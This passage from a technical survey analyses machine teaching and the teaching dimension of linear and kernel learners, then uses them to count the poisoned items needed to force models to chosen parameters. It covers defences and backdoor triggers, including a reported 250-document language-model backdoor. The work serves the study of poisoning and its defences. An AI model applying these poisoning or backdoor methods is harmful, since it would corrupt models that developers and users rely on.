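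For the SVM, however, the larger value, which is the one in the table, is always correct. The regularizer doesn't act on the bias b, so the optimality condition for b requires the positive and negative examples to contribute equally. Each class must therefore contribute at least half of λ‖w*‖². Since no single example can contribute more than 1, each class needs at least λ‖w*‖²/2 examples, rounded up.

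The three-item set narrowly fails to teach w*. In that task λ‖w*‖² is 2.0000009, so each class must contribute slightly more than 1, which a class with one example cannot do. The shortfall is less than one part in a million, much smaller than the relative error of 0.00005 found when checking the learned parameters. A failed search doesn't prove that no teaching set exists, and here even a successful search was misleading, because the solver works to a finite tolerance.

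For logistic regression, the bounds again allow three or four examples when λ‖w*‖² is between 0.557 and 0.835. Three examples, two of one class and one of the other, are enough up to about 0.775, because the lone example can have a smaller margin and so pull harder on the bias. Above that, the teacher needs four.

### Nonlinear learners

Kernel methods run a linear learner on transformed features φ(x), such as all products of two original features. This makes teaching harder because there may be no item x for which φ(x) points along the target, whereas in the linear case the teacher can always choose an item that does.

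Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron*, studied a learner with no regularizer, whose loss is zero for any correctly classified example. Now only the examples can single out a boundary, and even a linear perceptron with d features needs about d of them. For the target (−3, 3, 5), the teacher can use two items at right angles to the target and to each other, the negative of their sum, and one item on the target's positive side, all labelled +1. The first two items and the negative of their sum can only all be on the correct side if the learned vector is at right angles to each of them. That leaves the line through the target, and the fourth item picks the direction. (The zero vector also has zero loss, which the proof passes over.)

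With a polynomial kernel of degree k, the number of examples needed grows with the number of product features, which is 220 for ten original features and degree three. This assumes that enough items have transformed features at right angles to the target. With a Gaussian kernel, the number of features is infinite, and no finite set teaches the exact boundary. Kumar and colleagues therefore ask only for an expected loss within ε of the target's. They show that d to the power O(log²(1/ε)) examples are enough under smoothness assumptions on the data.

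*The Teaching Dimension of Regularized Kernel Learners* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adds the regularizer back. Such a learner always learns a weighted sum of kernel functions, each centred on a training item. If writing a target takes at least m of these functions, teaching it therefore takes at least m examples, and m are enough with a squared loss. With the linear kernel, every linear function is a single kernel function, so ridge regression again needs only one example. For polynomial kernels, the number of examples needed is at most the number of product features, and sometimes lower. In one test, a target that took four examples to teach without regularization took two with it.

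Qian and colleagues conclude that regularization makes teaching easier, reducing the number of examples a linear learner needs from about d to 1. For the SVM's loss, one example is enough only if the regularization is weak enough for the target, and no fixed λ is weak enough for all targets. Any regularization helps the teacher by making the solution unique, but stronger regularization requires more examples, such as the 25 copies needed for (3, 4).

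Even with a regularizer, the Gaussian kernel has an infinite teaching dimension, but Qian and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε² examples are enough for approximate teaching, under some technical conditions. They call this an exponential reduction. However, the claim compares two upper bounds, and their ε also includes the regularizer's penalty, so it doesn't show how much easier any particular target becomes to teach.

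Their experiments suggest that the number varies widely. They measured how many kernel functions it takes to reduce the excess loss to a fifth of what remains with a random 5% of the data. Ten were enough on each of four regression data sets, two of them synthetic. Of two classification data sets, Sonar took 149, and 400 were not enough for Adult, even when the comparison was with a random 1% of the data.

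Dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one, is almost the same problem, with the model trained on the full data as the target. *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets* (2023) covers kernel ridge regression with a finite set of random features that approximate the kernel. A small synthetic set can exactly reproduce the full-data solution in those features, and its size grows in proportion to the number of features.

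Even linear models do not always allow a simple formula. *On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners*, which Zhu co-wrote with Bharti, Wright and colleagues, studies learners that imitate demonstrated actions. The teacher has to find the smallest set of demonstrations that works for a whole family of linear learners, which is NP-hard when there are more than two possible actions.

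## What the counts say about an attacker

An attacker who poisons training data is a hostile teacher, and Zhu and colleagues described poisoning that way from the start. In 2013 Zhu wrote that optimal teaching "quantifies the power and limits" of such attackers. Liu and Zhu later wrote that teaching dimension "quantifies the difficulty of data-poisoning attacks".

The teacher in these results supplies the whole training set, may use any item, and knows exactly how the learner works. Zhu calls this teacher "almost omnipotent". Most attackers control only some of the training examples, called poisoned items, and have to outweigh the honest ones, called clean data. Neither paper works out how many poisoned items such an attacker needs, but their equations are enough to calculate it.

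### With clean data in the training set

For a Bayesian learner, clean data act as a stronger prior. To move the Gaussian learner with both variances equal to 1 from a prior mean of 0 to a target of 1, an attacker needs only one example, at 2, if there are no clean data. If the learner has also seen 1,000 clean examples that average 0, a single poisoned example has to be at 1,002. If no example may exceed 2, the attacker needs 1,001 poisoned examples to overcome the same clean data. Likewise, the learner with three outcomes needs at least 50 examples to bring its average estimate to the target without clean data, and at least 5,050 if it has also seen 1,000 clean examples in the proportions of its prior.

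For linear learners, the clean items enter the optimality condition. Their pulls are fixed once the target is fixed, so the attacker has to supply the missing pull, r. In ridge regression, one item can still produce any r, because its label can be as large as necessary.

For an SVM without a bias term, r is λθ* minus the sum of y·x over the clean items whose margin under the target is below 1. If r is not zero and no clean item lies exactly on the margin, the attacker needs

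max(1, ⌈r·θ*⌉)

poisoned items. The reasoning is the same as without clean data, with r in place of λθ*. (Clean items exactly on the margin can supply part of the pull themselves, which may lower the count.)

In a toy case with one feature, there are 1,000 clean items, all at x = 1 with the label 1, and λ is 1. The attacker wants the weight −1, which reverses every decision.

| Attacker's goal | No clean data, any items | 1,000 clean items, any poisoned items | 1,000 clean items, poisoned features and labels between −1 and 1 |
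|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, weight exactly −1 | 1 | 1 | 8,004 |
| SVM, weight exactly −1 | 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Logistic regression, weight exactly −1 | 4 | 2,629 | 2,723 |
| Any of the three, any negative weight | 1 | 1 | 1,001 |

A count of items means little unless the size of each item is limited. For ridge regression, the single item can be x = 1 with the label −2,002. For the SVM, one item at x = 1,001 with the label −1 reverses the decisions, although the learned weight is then only −1/1,001. If the attacker has to keep features to size 1, reversing the decisions takes 1,001 items, which together have the same total influence on the SVM as the one large item.

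With such a limit, ridge regression becomes the hardest of the three to force exactly, where before it was the easiest. Items at x = 1 with the label −1 never bring its weight all the way to −1, however many there are, because the label doesn't overshoot the target's prediction. The attacker's best option is to place items at x = ½ with the label −1, which overshoots the target's prediction of −½.

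The count also depends heavily on the target. Reducing the SVM's weight from 1 to ½ takes one item of size 999.5, and the attacker needs more items only if their size is limited. The clean data already push the weight in the target's direction, so the attacker only has to weaken their effect.

### Edits and effort

Mei and Zhu's *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), published a year before the ICML paper on linear learners, studies an attacker who edits an existing data set. As in Zhu's 2013 framework, the attacker minimizes loss plus effort, but the effort now measures the edits. Searching over data sets would normally require retraining the learner on each candidate. Mei and Zhu replaced the training step with the learner's optimality condition, which the attacker can use to calculate how a small change in the data changes the model.

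In one experiment, the attacker edited data on 1,600 wines, with 11 measurements each, to make an SVM rate wine as if only alcohol mattered. The effort, a scaled sum of squared changes to the features, was 370, compared with 515 for a simple baseline that moved each wine separately. In another, the attacker edited data on 4,601 emails to make a logistic regression spam filter ignore how often the word "credit" appears. The effort was 232, compared with 390 for setting that feature to zero in every email. Planning the edits jointly took less effort in both experiments, but the baselines were crude, and the effort scores don't measure how many examples the attacker had to change.

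A third experiment shows why that matters. The data were the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. Ordinary regression finds a decline of about 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the recorded numbers. Mei and Zhu tried two measures of effort:

- If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole record. With a slope of exactly −0.1, it lowers the early years and raises the late ones by at most five days each, and leaves only 1950 alone.
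- If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last year. That year's number has to rise by about 172 days.

One attack alters 100 examples and the other alters only one, but both flatten the trend completely. Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts could look for attacks by checking the most extreme items. This would expose the single altered year at once but would probably miss the tilt, since a change of five days is small for a lake's ice season.

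Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, considered attackers with fewer options, such as one who can only flip labels. Each flip uses its own share of a fixed budget, so choosing which labels to flip is a knapsack problem. Within that budget, the attacker maximizes how well the altered labels fit the target, which tends to move the learner toward the target but does not guarantee that the learner reaches it. In the toy case, an attacker who flips an SVM's training labels needs 501 flips to reach −1, about half the number of items an attacker would otherwise have to add, because each flip removes a clean item as well as creating a poisoned one.

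### Bounds on real data

Later work included clean data in the definition of the problem. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) proved a lower bound by comparing the target with rival models. If a rival fits the clean data better than the target does, the poisoned items have to make up the difference, and each can contribute only a limited amount. In the toy case, the SVM's total loss on the clean data, including the regularizer, is 10.01 lower for the weight −0.99 than for the target −1. Each poisoned item can reduce that gap by at most 0.01, so the attacker needs at least 1,001 items, the same number as before.

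They also built an attack that adds items one at a time. For SVMs, they compared the number of items it added with the bound for the model it actually produced.

| Data | Clean items | Effect of the attack | Items used | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | Accuracy falls from 98.9% to 94.6% | 1,737 | 874 |
| Images of the digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | Accuracy falls from 98.9% to 85.9% | 6,192 | 4,904 |
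| Census records | 15,682 | Accuracy on one chosen group falls from 100% to 0.5% | 1,866 | 1,667 |

An attacker needs at least 874 poisoned images, or about 7% of the clean data, to produce the first of these models, which lowers accuracy by four points. Forcing a particular model therefore takes many poisoned examples in this setting. For the census records, the gap is narrow, so a better attack could produce the same model with only slightly fewer. The bound doesn't rule out a different model that does as much damage with fewer poisoned examples.

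Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, expressed the limit as a ratio of poisoned to clean items. Below a threshold ratio, no poisoned set can make the target satisfy the optimality condition. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, so any positive share of poisoned data can reach any target, even if all of it is at a single point. For the toy case, their formula gives a threshold of 1 for the SVM and about 2.63 for logistic regression, in line with the table above.

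They estimated thresholds between 0.98 and 2.48 for five image classifiers, four of them neural networks. By these estimates, an attacker would need about as much poisoned data as clean data, or more, to reach the chosen models. The estimates use the formula for two classes, which matched the experiments better. The minimums they could prove for these classifiers are roughly 4 to 11 times lower.

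An attacker who only wants to do damage can stop well short of the threshold. On handwritten digits, the target for logistic regression was a model whose accuracy was 70.9 points lower than the clean model's, and the threshold for reaching it was a poisoned set 1.15 times the size of the clean data. A poisoned set a tenth the size of the clean data lowered accuracy by 63.8 points, and one of 3% lowered it by 23. A count based on exact teaching can therefore make a learner look much safer than it is.

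These large losses depended on extreme items. With 10% poisoning, the loss fell from 63.8 points to 26.8 when Lu and colleagues kept the poisoned images within the range of the clean ones. Sever, a defence that removes training items with unusual effects on the model, reduced it only to 59.8, and both defences together reduced it to 25.5. With 3% poisoning, Sever did relatively better, cutting the loss from 22.8 points to 12.8, about as much as the limit on pixel values did. A limit on item size is easy to enforce and seems to be the more dependable of the two defences as the share of poisoned data grows.

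They also tested a defence that splits the training data into thousands of parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. A poisoned item can then influence only one vote. With 3,000 parts and 0.8% poisoned data, the defence cut the loss for logistic regression from 8.3 points to 4.2, but the split by itself lowered accuracy on clean data from 92.4% to 90.0%.

### Differential privacy as a defence

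A learner can also be designed to limit the influence of each training item. Differential privacy, developed to protect the people whose records are in a data set, does this by adding random noise to the training process or to the finished model. In its basic form, it ensures that changing one training item changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection.

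Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on poisoning. Suppose the attacker's cost is the squared distance between the learned model and the target, averaged over the noise. Each changed item can reduce this cost by at most a factor of e^ε, so reducing it to 1/τ of its original value takes at least

(log τ)/ε

changed items, rounded up. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who wants to cut the cost to a tenth has to change at least 24 items. With ε = 1, the bound is only three.

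This rules out the single-item attack that defeats ordinary ridge regression, at least when ε is small. But the bound doesn't grow with the amount of clean data: it is 24 whether there are a thousand clean items or a million. It also weakens exponentially as the attacker changes more items. A common looser form of differential privacy, which allows a small probability δ of exceeding the limit, gives an even weaker guarantee.

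In Ma and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded once the attacker could poison enough items, but they fell short of what the bound allows. Either differential privacy protects better than the theory guarantees or stronger attacks exist, and the researchers left the question open. The noise added for privacy also makes the model less accurate when nobody is attacking.

### An attacker who has to guess

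All these attackers know the learner and the clean data. An attacker who isn't sure which learner is in use faces the same problem as a teacher with several learners, which Zhu and colleagues also studied for ridge regression. If two ridge learners have different regularization weights, no finite training set teaches both of them the same nonzero target exactly. Approximate teaching is possible. With one feature, items no larger than 1 and weights λ anywhere from λ_L to λ_U, getting every learner within δ of the target takes

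(λ_U − λ_L)|θ*|/(2δ) − (λ_L + λ_U)/2

items, rounded up, and at least one unless the target is already within δ of zero. For a target of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and λ between 1 and 10, this is 40 items. Without the limit on size, a single item at about 6.3 would do.

Uncertainty about λ matters less when there is a lot of clean data, because the data outweigh the regularizer. In the toy case, an attacker who assumes λ is 1 when it is really 10 still moves the ridge weight to −0.99.

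Misjudging the clean data harms the attack more. If there are 1,100 clean items instead of 1,000, the same ridge attack moves the weight only to −0.82, and the SVM attack with 1,001 items of size 1 fails completely, leaving the weight at 1. The SVM attacker can guard against this by sending more items than necessary. For example, 2,000 items produce a weight of exactly −1 for any number of clean items up to 1,999.

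In *Teaching a Black-Box Learner* (2019), Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, including Zhu, studied a teacher who doesn't know what kinds of hypotheses the learner considers. They proved that if the teacher cannot interact with the learner, it can do no better than give random examples. A teacher who can observe the learner's responses can find a teaching set close to the smallest one. Querying a model as it learns may therefore help an attacker more than adding a few extra items.

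### Triggers and single predictions

Many attackers don't need to control the whole model. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and leaves the model otherwise unchanged. This goal is much less demanding than forcing every parameter to a chosen value, and clean data do little to prevent it.

To see why, suppose the SVM in the toy case has a second feature, the trigger, which is 0 in all 1,000 clean items. The attacker wants the learner to keep its weight of 1 on the first feature but learn a weight of −2 on the trigger, so that any ordinary item with the trigger switched on gets the opposite label. Two poisoned items at (1, 1), both labeled −1, are enough. They would also be enough with a million clean items, because clean items don't constrain the trigger's weight. Reversing the decisions on ordinary items takes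 1,001 poisoned items of the same size, and that number grows with the clean data.

A similar pattern has turned up in language models, which are far from linear. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. That number was nearly constant for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models had trained on far more clean text, so a much smaller share of poisoned data was enough. A defender who assumed that a tiny poisoned share was harmless would have been wrong about this attack. Teaching dimension, however, counts the examples needed to force a learner into any chosen set of parameters, and the result does not show that 250 documents could do that to a language model.

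Other attackers want to change the prediction for one particular input. These attacks are usually tested by their average success rate over randomly chosen inputs. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this average hides how much inputs differ in how hard they are to poison. They developed measures that predict this difficulty using only the clean model. They recommend judging attacks on the hardest inputs and concentrating defences on the most vulnerable ones.
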